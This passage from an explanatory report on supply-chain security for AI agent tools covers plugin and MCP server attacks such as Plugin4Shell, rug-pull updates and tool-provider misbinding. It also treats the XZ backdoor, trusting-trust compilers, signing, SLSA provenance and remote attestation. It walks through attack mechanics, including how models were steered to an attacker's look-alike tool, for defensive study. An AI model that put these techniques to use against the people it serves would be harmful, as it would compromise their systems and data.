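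AIR's claim that the flaw affected millions of agents needs some qualification. GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot did not work for plugins hosted there. Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub cited this restriction in its reply to the researchers, who answered that Copilot also installs plugins from other hosts. AIR demonstrated working attacks on all four agents, but it also sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected. The number of users who had a plugin from a vulnerable host may also be smaller than the number who had a vulnerable agent.

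A marketplace could protect its users from the branch-name trick by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub. But this would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support, and it would not help with Gemini CLI. A complete fix has to come from each agent's developer, and by late September only two of the four developers had released one.

| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released in June |
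| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0, and AIR confirmed the fix in August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it and directs users to its newer agent, Antigravity |

Digital Matters found no public advisory from any of the four vendors and no CVE number, which security teams use to track a flaw. A company that relied on advisories and CVE listings might not have known that its pins were unreliable.

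### What a publisher's signature adds

A hash record covers only one release, so each new release needs its own record. An application that has the publisher's public key can recognize every release the publisher has signed.

Signing helps most when the publisher keeps the private key away from the servers that store and deliver the code. In May 2025, researchers at the security firm Hacktron reported a flaw in GNU Savannah, the site that hosts the source code of Bash, a command shell found on almost every Linux system. They were able to log in as Bash's maintainer and could have given themselves the right to change the code. But the maintainer signs each Bash release himself. iTnews' *Flaw in GNU's code forge could have let attackers backdoor Bash* explains that a planted change would therefore probably have had to get past him first.

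Hashes that a project publishes next to its downloads don't offer this separation. Pillar Security describes an attack in which someone used a stolen access token to delete 97 of a project's releases from GitHub, along with their checksums (published hashes), and release a malicious editor extension. An attacker with that much control could also replace a file and post a matching hash. A user who recorded the original hash at the time of the review could still detect the change.

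Signatures would have had different effects in the cases from 2025 and 2026. The attacker who placed altered copies of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's cache had no access to Anthropic's account. If Cursor had required a signature made with a key that only Anthropic held, the altered packages would have failed the check. A signature would not have protected postmark-mcp users who trusted its publisher, since he issued both the harmless and the malicious releases and could have signed them all. Users who required a signature from Postmark itself would have rejected the package from the start, but they would have needed to know that Postmark had a signing key and where to find it.

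If an attacker steals the private key, the publisher can revoke it after discovering the theft. But the revocation has to reach every application that trusts the key, and users then have to work out which releases came before the theft. Public signature logs, such as the one kept by the open-source project Sigstore, can help them do this.

A valid signature also doesn't show that a release is current. Someone who controls the download site can offer an old release with a known security hole, and its signature will still verify. To prevent this, the application has to either check for downgrades and refuse them, or use signatures only to decide which releases are worth reviewing and then run only the release that matches a stored hash.

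### Signed definitions, signed manifests and the wrong provider

Some proposals apply signatures to the parts of a tool that the model reads. Kan and colleagues discuss ETDI, a 2025 proposal for MCP by Bhatt, Narajala and Habler. It combines digitally signed tool definitions with version tracking and checks on the resources a tool may access. The signature no longer verifies if an attacker rewrites a signed description in transit. If the provider rewrites the description after the user has approved it, which is known as a "rug pull", the application can detect the change.

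A signature on a tool's definition alone doesn't cover its code. The malicious updates in the ETUDE experiments kept the tool's name, description and input schema, so a signature over those three fields would have remained valid. The provider can cover the code by signing a manifest, a file that lists everything in a release with its hash. The application verifies the signature, checks each file's hash against the list, and refuses the release if a file is missing, altered or not on the list. The manifest can also include the definition and the dependencies.

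Even a tool that passes all these checks may be the wrong tool for the request. MCP requires tool names to be unique within one server, but two servers connected to the same application can offer tools with the same name. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) studied what they call tool-provider misbinding, where a request meant for one provider's tool goes to an attacker's tool instead. The attacker in their study only runs another server that the user has connected, without breaking into anything or altering anyone's code.

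The trusted server in the experiment offered a tool for fetching and storing datasets, and the attacker's server offered a competing tool. The 12 versions of the competing tool differed in name (identical to the trusted tool's or unrelated), description (unrelated, copied, or reworded to sound more authoritative) and input schema (suited to the task or not). The researchers tested each version on five models.

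The attack worked best when the attacker's tool had the same name as the legitimate one, a description that suited the task and a compatible schema. An authoritative description and a compatible schema could mislead a model even when the names differed. When the two tools looked alike, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 often called the attacker's tool, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 more often asked the user which one to use. Gemini 2.5 Pro did both.

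A more capable model wouldn't solve this problem, because if the attacker copies the name, description and schema exactly, no model can use those fields to choose correctly. Asking the user prevents a silent mistake, but the user then has to know which server is the right one. Anbiaee and colleagues argue that the application should add a verified provider identity to the tool's name, description, schema and other metadata, and enforce it. An application could do this by recording which approved server each tool comes from and sending that tool's calls only to that server.

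A rule against unreviewed servers would also make the attack harder, because the attacker's server has to be connected before the model can choose its tool. A reviewer who examines each server separately might still approve the attacker's, since a tool with a copied name may contain no suspicious code. To notice the copying, the reviewer has to compare the server's tool definitions with those of the tools already in use.

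### When to accept an update

Strict pinning holds back security fixes along with malicious updates, and attackers can move quickly once a flaw is known. Details of the two PHP flaws leaked on 20 October 2026, a day before the fix. According to *PHP2Shell*, one security company saw attackers scanning for vulnerable servers five and a half hours before the fix was released. Elastic Security Labs' *wp2shell hits WordPress* reports that attack programs appeared on GitHub within hours after researchers disclosed a serious flaw in WordPress in July. Neither case involved agents, but a company that included PHP in its approval records and reviewed changes once a week could have kept running the vulnerable version for days after the fix.

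Waiting briefly before installing a new release gives other people time to find out if it is malicious. Endor Labs' scanner flagged the SANDWORM_MODE packages within minutes of publication, so a company that waited even a day before installing new packages could have learned of the danger first. Waiting helps much less against a backdoor that stays dormant until a certain date, or one that nobody examines.

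How long to delay an update depends partly on who can reach the tool. The PHP and WordPress flaws were so dangerous because anyone on the internet could send a request to a vulnerable website. A local tool server that exchanges messages only with its own application is harder to reach, because an attacker would have to get harmful input to it through the agent, for instance in a web page that the agent passes to the tool. A few days' delay is therefore usually less risky for a local tool than for a public server, although a tool that processes files from strangers should be updated sooner.

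Release notes are a poor basis for deciding which updates are urgent. Digital Matters found that the notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 covered dropped connections, scrolling and plugin loading speed, but not the Plugin4Shell fix. A company that accepted updates early only when the notes described a security problem would have left its pins vulnerable to the attack. Attackers can also exploit such a policy by presenting a malicious release as an urgent fix.

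A claim of urgency therefore justifies reviewing a release sooner, but not skipping the review. The reviewer can start with the differences between the approved release and the new one, including any changed dependencies. For postmark-mcp 1.0.16, this would have meant reading one added line. If the old version has a serious flaw and nobody can review the new one in time, the company can switch the tool off until the review is done.

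Once the new release is approved, the company also has to restart the tool, because a running program keeps using the old code in memory. The PHP guide gives administrators the same instruction. Until the restart, the files on disk can match the new approval record while the old version still answers the agent's calls.

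## Tracing a release back to its source: build provenance and reproducible builds

Reviewers of an open-source tool usually read the code in its public repository, but users run a package that somebody built from that code. Building can mean compiling source code into machine code, bundling many JavaScript files into one, or packing the files into an archive. An attacker who tampers with the build or replaces the finished package can deliver a backdoor that never appears in the repository.

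Attackers have tampered with software both on the servers that distribute it and during the build. In 2010 and 2011 they broke into the servers that distributed the file-transfer programs ProFTPD and vsFTPd, and put backdoors in the release packages. Anyone who then gave vsFTPd the username ":)" got full control of the machine (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026, *Not In My Git Yard*). In the SolarWinds attack, malware on the company's build system rewrote a source file once the compiler started (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*). The resulting update carried a valid signature, and about 18,000 organizations downloaded it (Enyedi, 2026, *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*).

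### How the XZ Utils release differed from its repository

XZ Utils is a set of compression programs with a library, liblzma. Enyedi cites a count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that depend on it. In February 2024, a co-maintainer using the name Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 with a backdoor in the library. Freund (2024) disclosed the backdoor on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. He had noticed that SSH logins on some Debian machines used too much processor time, and measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

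Jia Tan split the attack between the repository and the release archives. The repository contained two files that looked like test data for the compression code but held most of the backdoor in scrambled form. The release archives also contained an altered copy of `build-to-host.m4`, a script that helps configure the build. The two test files did nothing without this script, and the repository didn't contain it, so the attack began when someone built the library from a release archive.

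1. The altered script decoded the first test file into a second script and ran it.
2. The second script checked its surroundings. It continued only on 64-bit Intel-type Linux machines, with the usual GNU compiler and linker, and during the build of a Debian or RPM package.
3. It extracted a piece of compiled code from the second test file.
4. The build linked this code into liblzma. On several Linux distributions the SSH server loads that library, so the holder of the attacker's private key could run commands on the server without logging in.

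GitHub, which hosted the project, generates an archive of the repository for every release, and developers can also upload their own. Freund found the malicious line in the uploaded archives but not in the generated ones. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, point out that generated archives carry no signature from the developer, whereas Jia Tan's uploads came with signature files. A distribution that preferred signed archives would therefore have chosen the backdoored ones.

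A file-by-file comparison of an uploaded archive with the repository would have shown `build-to-host.m4` as an extra file. This might not have alarmed anyone, because developers of C programs commonly add generated build files to the archives they upload. To find the malicious line, someone would have had to compare the script with the original that Jia Tan had copied. The file-by-file comparison would not have flagged the test files, because they were the same in the archive and the repository.

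Building from uploaded archives was widespread. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing server software depends on. Only 10 used the archive generated from the repository, and the researchers could not work out where the code for 9 had come from. They recommend that a build service create the release archives, following instructions that anyone can read in the repository. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) instead proposes isolating the phases of a build from one another, and finds that this would have kept the backdoor out of liblzma.

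### One release from commit to installation

Build provenance is a signed record of the source, the build system and the steps that produced a release. For example, a developer might publish version 2.4.0 of an email tool on npm with provenance.

1. The developer commits the source code to a public repository.
2. A hosted build service, such as GitHub Actions, fetches that commit, runs the project's build instructions and produces the package.
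3. The service writes the provenance record. It contains the package's hash, the repository and commit, the build instructions and the identity of the service. The usual format comes from in-toto, a framework for verifiable statements about the steps of a software supply chain.
4. The service signs the record through Sigstore, an open-source signing system. It first proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate that expires soon afterwards. The certificate ties the signing key to that identity.
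5. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log that accepts additions but no changes or deletions.
6. The developer's package and its record go to npm.
7. Before installation, a program on the user's machine hashes the package and compares the result with the record. It checks the signature and the log entry, and then compares the repository and the build service with the ones the user expects.

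Users can easily forget to check that the record names the repository they expect. Anyone can build a malicious package from their own repository on an uncompromised build service and receive a genuine, correctly signed record. The developer of postmark-mcp could have done this, and only a user who expected the record to name Postmark's own repository would have rejected his package.

Short-lived certificates remove the need for a long-term private key, which an attacker might steal. The log also lets developers notice signatures they didn't make, but only if they watch it.

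How much a record proves depends on who could have forged it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification that grades this. The current version, 1.2, came out in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). Its *Build* page lists four levels, from 0 to 3, though some descriptions still mention a Level 4 from the first draft.

| Build level | What it requires | How hard the record is to forge |
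|---|---|---|
| **0** | Nothing | There may be no record |
| **1** | A provenance record, which may be unsigned | Trivial |
| **2** | A hosted build service that generates and signs the record | Takes a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| **3** | A hardened service that keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Takes a vulnerability that most attackers could not exploit |

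The difference between Levels 2 and 3 matters because a build runs code that the service's operator didn't write, including the project's own scripts and often those of its dependencies. At Level 2, that code might reach the part of the service that produces the record. In one example from SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, the service generates the record on the same machine that runs the build, where an attacker can interfere with it.

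Even a Level 3 record covers only one build. SLSA sets no requirement for the dependencies, so a tool at Level 3 can contain a library at Level 0. If that library has a backdoor, the build service will include the backdoor in the package and sign an accurate record of the build. The record may not list the library, because a complete list of dependencies is only a best-effort goal.

Version 1.2 also added a Source Track, which grades how a project controls changes to its code. Its second level covers the history of changes and evidence of how each was made. Its third covers continuous enforcement of the project's rules, which might require a second person to approve every change. Two more tracks, for the build environment and for dependencies, were still in development when SLSA announced version 1.2.

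Each link in the chain stops a different attack.

| Link | An attack it stops | An attack it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewed commit** | One developer adds a backdoor alone | Two developers collude, or the reviewer misses the backdoor |
| **Hosted build** | Malware on the developer's laptop alters the package | An attacker takes over the build service, or a dependency is malicious |
| **Signed provenance record** | Someone swaps the package after the build, or builds it from other code than they claim | The commit in the record contains the backdoor |
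| **Short-lived certificate and public log** | Someone steals a long-term signing key | Someone takes over an account that can start official builds |
| **Check at installation** | The package comes from the wrong repository or build service | The user expects the attacker's repository |

The chain also moves trust from many developers to a few build services. SLSA recommends this because experts can examine a few services closely, and programs can then check thousands of packages automatically. But it also makes each service more valuable to an attacker. The draft of SLSA's *Build Environment track* describes hosted services as attractive targets because they have access to developers' secrets and sign the records.

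### Malicious changes by an authorized maintainer

If distributions had accepted only archives that a build service had made from the repository, a provenance check would have rejected the archives Jia Tan uploaded with the XZ backdoor. As a maintainer, however, Jia Tan could have committed the altered script to the repository instead, and the service would then have built the backdoor and signed an accurate provenance record for it.

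That would still have put the attacker at a disadvantage, because the malicious line would have been in the project's public history, where other developers could read it, instead of in an archive that few people unpack. SLSA claims only this benefit against malicious producers of open-source software, and it offers no protection against malicious producers who keep their source closed. A draft of its threats page gives XZ as an example of a producer deliberately shipping malicious code.

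Review by a second person doesn't stop every malicious change. SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, a page from an earlier release candidate, lists three situations as outside the specification's scope: two trusted developers collude, a malicious change looks harmless to the reviewer, or a reviewer approves changes without reading them. It also describes a popular extension whose author sells it to a new owner, who then adds hidden code to mine cryptocurrency. Every record for such a release could be genuine even though its code is malicious.

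Koch (2026) similarly argues in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* that a signed provenance record can establish what an artifact is and how it was produced, but not that it is safe or does what its users require. Finding a malicious change that passes these checks requires examining the code or its behaviour. In tests by Kokkonis and colleagues, one method that compares a new release's behaviour with that of the previous release caught 83 percent of backdoored releases, with false alarms on 4.3 percent of harmless ones.

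### Rebuilding the package independently

Users who rely on a provenance record have to trust the build service. If the build is reproducible, other people can check the service's work, because anyone who builds the same source in the same specified way gets identical bytes. The check would go as follows for the email tool.

1. The developer publishes the source, the build instructions and the exact version of every build tool and dependency.
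2. Somebody with no connection to the build service builds the package on their own machine.
3. They hash the result and compare it with the hash of the package on npm.

If the hashes match, the published package contains what the source and build tools produce, and tampering with only one of the two builds would have caused a mismatch. Harmless differences, such as the current time being written into the package, can also cause a mismatch. Developers have to remove these differences first, or the comparison will raise so many false alarms that people ignore it.

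This check can run continuously. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes a monitor for a Linux distribution's archive that rebuilds every changed package and raises an alarm if the rebuilt package's hash differs from the published one. Lins and colleagues suggest combining rebuilds with a public log in which each entry links a package's hash to a specific version of the source. If someone stole a developer's signing key and published a false release, the developer could find it in the log, and anyone could rebuild the package from the source version in its entry.

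A rebuild of XZ 5.6.0 would have missed the backdoor if it had started from the uploaded archive, because the distribution and the rebuilder would both have used the altered script and produced the same backdoored library. The script checked for a Debian or RPM package build, so someone who compiled the library by hand would have received a clean copy. A proper reproducibility check follows the distribution's own build procedure, so it would have met the script's conditions and produced a library whose hash matched the distribution's.

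Independent rebuilding is one optional way to meet SLSA's build requirements. The rebuilders must be independent because if they all run the same build software, an attacker can use a flaw in it to compromise all of them. Companies that keep their source closed would have to open it to outsiders or run several separate build systems themselves, which is expensive.

Many agent tools should be fairly easy to rebuild. A tool server in plain Python or JavaScript may need no compilation, so building it mostly means packing files, and a reviewer can compare the package with the repository directly. If the developer has bundled the tool into a single file, it is harder to compare by eye, and a reproducible build is more useful. Reproducible builds also help with remote attestation, because a hash reported by a distant machine is easier to interpret if users can rebuild the software and get the same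 hash.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

A rebuild still depends on the programs that perform it. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed that a compiler can spread a backdoor that appears in no source code. Developers usually compile a compiler's source with an existing copy of the same compiler. Malka and colleagues summarize the attack.

1. The attacker adds two rules to the compiler's source code. Under the first, the compiler inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles a chosen program, such as the one that checks passwords. Under the second, it inserts both rules whenever it compiles its own source.
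2. The attacker compiles this source and gets a malicious compiler.
3. The attacker deletes the two rules from the source, and then distributes the clean source with the malicious compiler.
4. A cautious user reads the source, finds nothing wrong and rebuilds the compiler from it. The user has only the malicious compiler to do this with, so the new compiler contains both rules again.
5. The user compiles the password program, also from clean source, and gets a version with the backdoor.

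Thompson built a prototype, but the backdoor persists only if the malicious compiler recognizes its own source code. If developers change that source enough, the compiler may no longer recognize it, and the backdoor will disappear from the next version without anyone having noticed it.

In 2005, David Wheeler proposed diverse double-compiling, a test for such compilers. Let $A$ be the compiler under suspicion, $s$ its published source code, and $T$ a second compiler from independent developers. Write $X(s)$ for the program that a compiler $X$ produces from $s$. Before the test, the tester confirms that $A(s) = A$, meaning that the compiler reproduces itself exactly from its published source. Thompson's compiler would pass this check because it copies its hidden rules into the compiler it produces.

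1. The tester compiles $s$ with the second compiler, which gives $A_1 = T(s)$.
2. The tester compiles $s$ again, this time with the result, which gives $A_2 = A_1(s)$.
3. The tester compares $A_2$ with $A$, byte for byte.

The second compilation is necessary because different compilers translate the same source into different machine code, so $A_1$ and $A$ would differ even if neither had a backdoor. But if $A$ has no backdoor, both programs follow the instructions in $s$ and should produce the same output from the same input. With $s$ as the input, $A$ produces $A$ and $A_1$ produces $A_2$, so $A$ and $A_2$ must match.

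Suppose $A$ contains Thompson's hidden rules. The rules are not in $s$, and $T$ doesn't insert them, so neither $A_1$ nor $A_2$ has them. The comparison in step 3 then fails.

Wheeler's test therefore assumes that $T$ doesn't insert the same hidden rules when it compiles $s$. The second compiler may have bugs, or even a backdoor, as long as these don't affect the result. To pass the test, an attacker would have to compromise both compilers in a matching way, which is much harder than compromising one. The test also requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. A match shows only that $A$ corresponds to its source, so a backdoor written openly into $s$ would appear in both binaries and they would still match.

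The assumption must also hold for the other build tools. Malka and colleagues demonstrated this with a self-copying backdoor in `strip`, a utility that removes unneeded information from finished programs. If both sides of Wheeler's comparison use the same tampered utility, the results match and the test passes. Reproducible builds have the same weakness when every rebuilder starts from the same tools.

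A tampered bundler could likewise add a backdoor to every JavaScript agent tool built with it, and each provenance record would correctly list a clean commit. Two rebuilders using the same bundler would get identical packages, both with the backdoor.

Projects such as GNU Guix, a software distribution, reduce this risk by starting from as little precompiled software as possible. Guix begins with a binary program of a few hundred bytes, small enough for a person to inspect, and uses it to build all its compilers and tools from source code. This takes considerable work, and a company that uses a few agent tools is unlikely to do it alone, but it can choose a build environment whose developers have done it.

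### What package registries offer for agent tools

Users install many local tool servers, including Postmark's, as ordinary npm packages, so npm's rules determine what evidence comes with them. Entries in the official MCP registry point to packages stored on registries such as npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, so evidence about how the code was built has to come from those package registries.

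npm introduced provenance records signed through Sigstore in 2023, and PyPI followed with a similar scheme in 2024. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, compares eight package registries and classes npm's scheme as opt-in. In his comparison, neither npm nor PyPI makes the user's installer enforce such a check. A user can verify npm packages with a separate command, which by his estimate takes 100 to 500 milliseconds per package. An agent application that downloads and starts a tool server in one step leaves little opportunity to run it.

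A missing provenance record is weak evidence of an attack, because honest developers may never have created one. The evidence is stronger if earlier releases of the same tool had records and the newest does not. A company can also approve only tools with provenance from a repository it has chosen, though this excludes some useful ones.

A skill that consists of written instructions and a few scripts often has no build step, so its provenance would be a signed statement that its files match a certain commit. This could reveal a copy that someone had altered after publication. However, the attackers on skills.sh published clones under their own names and later changed them, so the clones' provenance could have been accurate and would have led back to the attackers' own repositories. SLSA does not directly address such look-alike packages, but notes that a link to the source repository can support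 other defences. For example, a registry could warn users when a skill resembles a popular one but comes from a different repository.

### Proof of which registry delivered a package

Provenance records typically leave out which registry delivered the package. McCann argues that this allows dependency confusion, an attack on companies that use both a private and a public registry. Suppose a company keeps a tool called `@acme/mail` on its private registry, and an attacker publishes a package with the same name and a higher version number on the public one. If the company's installer searches both, it may choose the attacker's package because it looks newer. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that this worked against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organizations.

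McCann proposes that every registry have its own signing key.

1. The developer signs the package.
2. The registry checks the developer's signature and their right to use the name, and then adds its own signature.
3. The user's configuration lists which registry may deliver packages whose names begin with `@acme`, with the fingerprint of that registry's key.
4. The installer rejects any `@acme` package without a signature from that key.

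In McCann's own implementation, the checks took one to two milliseconds. He gives a proof that the probability of a successful attack is zero, but the proof assumes that nobody can steal a registry's key or break into the private registry. In practice, an attacker who could edit the user's configuration might replace both the list and the fingerprint, so he recommends keeping them in separate files. McCann's company built the system, and other registries are compared on the features that system offers.

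The scheme would help a company whose agents use internal tools, but it would not have protected users from postmark-mcp, which they deliberately installed from the public registry.

### Bills of materials and official guidance

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software, usually with their versions. Two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. If researchers find a backdoor in a library, a company with an SBOM for each of its tools can search the SBOMs for that library and switch off the affected tools within minutes. Without SBOMs, somebody has to unpack every tool to check whether it contains the library.

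An SBOM would not have revealed the backdoor in postmark-mcp, because the developer added a line to the tool's own code rather than a new component. An SBOM is also only as reliable as the process that produced it, since an attacker who controls the build can leave a component out. SLSA compares an SBOM to the ingredient label on food and its own rules to the hygiene standards that make the label credible. The two work well together because a provenance record can show how the SBOM was produced, while the SBOM gives more detail about components than provenance records usually contain.

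Koch describes extensions to both formats that let them list an AI system's models, datasets and configurations as well as its software libraries. After an incident involving an agent, investigators could use such a list to see which model chose the tools and which tool servers were connected at the time. Koch warns against treating a component's presence on the list as permission to use it.

Official guidance for software in general already covers much of this. SLSA belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. In its Secure Software Development Framework, the US standards agency NIST asks producers to collect, protect and share provenance data for all components of each release, and suggests an SBOM as one way to do so. Neither was written for agents, but a local tool server is an ordinary software package, so its developer can follow both now.

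Enyedi goes further and proposes repositories of modules that people have reviewed for security. Human developers and AI agents would assemble software from these modules, each of which would come with provenance and an explicit description of its interface. Human review can catch a malicious commit that a provenance check misses, but it is slow, and reviewers would have to repeat it for every new release.

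## Proving which code runs on a tool server: remote attestation

The user of a remote tool has no files to check against a hash, a signature or a provenance record. Asking the server for a hash of its code doesn't help, because a server with a backdoor can send the hash of the clean release. An encrypted connection proves that the user has reached the right address, but not which program runs there.

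In remote attestation, a server sends another machine evidence of which code the server has loaded. The server's hardware signs this evidence with a key that the server's software can't read, so the operator can't simply make it up.

### One attested call

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues define the standard roles in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier judges the evidence, and the relying party uses the verdict to decide what to do. A reference value provider supplies the measurements the verifier should expect. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware. One organization can fill several roles.

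Suppose a company's agents use an email tool on another firm's server. The agent application is the relying party, and the company runs its own verifier.

1. A reviewer examines a release of the tool, builds it, and works out the measurement that the server's hardware should report for it. A measurement is a hash of loaded code. The verifier stores this one as the reference value.
2. When an agent is about to use the tool, the verifier sends the server a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
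3. The server's hardware signs its current measurement together with the nonce, and the server sends this report back.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate for the signing key. It also checks the nonce, which prevents the server from sending an old report made before a change of code.
5. The verifier compares the measurement with the reference value and sends the result to the agent application.
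6. If the two match, the application sends the tool call.

The report format in step 4 differs between hardware platforms, so a verifier needs separate code for each. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (*TrustMee*, 2026) warn that this code handles data an attacker may have written, and that a bug in the code for one platform can compromise the verifier's judgments about every platform. Their verifier runs the platform-specific code in a sandbox and includes the code's hash in the result, so the relying party can decide whether to trust that code.

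A dishonest operator could also try using two machines, one that runs the clean release and answers the challenge, and another that runs the backdoored release and receives the email. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a secure link between the evidence and the environment it describes. The RA-TLS protocol, which *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) builds on, puts the report into the certificate that the server presents when it opens an encrypted connection. If the report also covers the connection's public key, and the matching private key never leaves the measured program, only that program can decrypt the email.

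### Measurement registers

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a component, often a separate chip, that stores keys and measurements. Version 2.0 defines 24 measurement registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only extend the register, which means combining the old value with the hash of a newly loaded component $c$:

$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(c))$$

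Here $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, and $\|$ means that the second value follows directly after the first.

Suppose the register starts at $r_0$, a string of zeros, and the machine loads the email server $A$ and then a mail library $B$. The register takes these values:

$$r_1 = H(r_0 \,\|\, H(A))$$

$$r_2 = H(r_1 \,\|\, H(B))$$

If the machine loads $B$ first, the final value is $H(H(r_0 \,\|\, H(B)) \,\|\, H(A))$, which differs from $r_2$ because the outer hash has a different input. If the machine never loads $B$, the register stays at $r_1$, which also differs from $r_2$.

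If the machine also loads a backdoor $C$, the register becomes $H(r_2 \,\|\, H(C))$. To hide $C$, the attacker would need a further input that returns the register to $r_2$, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. The registers that record a machine's start-up reset to zero only when the machine restarts.

The final value doesn't show which component caused a mismatch, so the machine usually also sends a log of the individual hashes. The verifier applies the rule to each entry in turn and checks that the result equals the signed value.

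The extension rule protects measurements already in the register, but it can't ensure that software records every component. Birkholz and colleagues explain that a TPM relies on another component to supply its measurements. During start-up, each stage measures the next one before running it. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can then measure applications.

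An altered kernel could skip measuring a backdoored email library, but the bootloader would already have recorded the altered kernel's hash, and the kernel can't erase that record. The chain is therefore only as reliable as its first stage, which the verifier trusts because the manufacturer vouches for it.

The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture can measure programs while the machine is running. Sasaki and colleagues cite experiments by Ruffin and others on a system that uses it. Unexpected operating system updates caused false alarms, and the experimenters found five vulnerabilities that let attackers avoid detection.

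### Trusted execution environments

A verifier that relies on a TPM has to know and trust all the software from the firmware up to the tool. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the verifier has less software to know and trust. A TEE is an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. This isolation is useful for remote tools because the server's operator normally controls the operating system and could otherwise read or alter the tool's memory.

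A TEE's measurement is a hash of the code and data present when the TEE starts (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026, *They don't care about this*). How much code the hash covers depends on the TEE technology.

| Hardware | What the report covers | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| **TPM** | Firmware, bootloader and kernel, plus any programs the kernel measures | All of that software, and protection against changes to it while it runs |
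| **Intel SGX** | The initial code and data of an enclave, a protected part of one program | The program outside the enclave, if it handles the user's data |
| **AMD SEV-SNP** | The initial contents of a virtual machine | Everything in the virtual machine, including its operating system |
| **Intel TDX** | The initial contents of a virtual machine, plus four registers that software can extend later | Everything in the virtual machine, and the software that extends the registers |

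SGX measures the least code, but this can leave important parts of a tool unmeasured. Sasaki and colleagues point out that an enclave produces the same valid report even when a malicious program calls it. For example, the enclave might hold the API token and send whatever email it receives, while the program outside adds a blind-copy address before passing the email in. They propose a separate program that measures the calling program and reports on it through a TPM, but the user must then trust the Linux kernel again, which SGX was meant to avoid.

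### Attested Tool-Server Admission

"Attested" doesn't always mean that hardware has measured the code. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes an extension to the Model Context Protocol in which each server publishes a short signed document at a fixed web address. The document states the server's name, publisher, version and the most sensitive level of data the server may handle. It can also list the internet hosts for which it is valid.

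Before using the server, the agent application checks that it trusts the signer's key, that the key hasn't expired, and that the signer may approve servers for that level of data. It then verifies the signature and checks that the level is high enough and the host is on the list. The application also keeps an allowlist of tools for each server and refuses calls to any other tool. Metere developed the system so that an agent could use Google's Gmail server without being able to call a tool that deletes every message.

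The document contains no hash of the server's code, and its version number is only text that the signer approved. The operator could therefore install a backdoored release of an email tool and keep publishing the same document. The application repeats its checks before each call, but they would all still pass because the document is the same. The document also has no expiry date of its own, though Metere lists one as future work. He leaves misbehaviour by an approved tool to other defences.

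All 48 of Metere's tests passed. In a larger trial, a language model generated 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the allowlist and 14,378 forged documents, and the system rejected all of them. These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the allowlist accepts only exact matches and the model had no signing key, so an attempt could have succeeded only if the program had a bug. The adversarial tests did find one such bug in an earlier version, which did not check the host properly.

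None of the reported tests replaced the code on an approved server, and Metere doesn't report how much delay the checks add. He also tried the system on Google's live Gmail server, where it allowed an approved tool and blocked another. But Google doesn't publish the signed document, so approval came from a signed file on the user's side. Metere works for Enclawed, the company that distributes the system.

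### ACLE-MCP

*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where the operator's code changes after the user has gained access to the server. An agent application usually presents an access token, issued under the OAuth standard, to prove that it may use a remote server. The token stays valid even if the server's program changes. Checking the program only at connection doesn't solve this, because the program may change later or the next call may go to a different machine.

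ACLE-MCP repeats the check for each sensitive call.

1. The agent application specifies the tool, the operation, the permitted inputs and any outside services the tool may use.
2. A verifier examines evidence about the program that should handle the call, and signs a result with the program's identity and the time.
3. A separate service combines this result with the user's OAuth permission and issues a lease, a short-lived permission for that call. The lease names the program and works only for the sender who requested it.
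4. A gate in front of the tool checks the lease and the age of the verifier's result. If the program, the sender and the call all match the lease, the gate passes the call to the tool.

In the main experiment on these parts, the full system blocked all 190 attack attempts and allowed all 30 harmless calls. Without the check on the program, 30 attacks succeeded, all involving compromised, substituted or mismatched programs. Without the limit on the age of the verifier's result, 20 attacks succeeded. In these, either the program's state had changed since the check or the attacker reused an old result.

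The age limit has to be very short. With a limit of 50 milliseconds, the system blocked every simulated attack that exploited the time between the check and the call. With 500 milliseconds it blocked 60 percent, and with five seconds it blocked none.

The researchers also tested agent tasks such as summarizing files and commenting on GitHub issues. The full system blocked all six kinds of misuse, including calls to the wrong tool and steps in the wrong order. But a simpler version that checked only the calls, without examining the program, blocked five of the six, so this test provides little evidence about the value of attestation. The 95th-percentile response time for harmless calls rose from 12.20 to 15.34 milliseconds.

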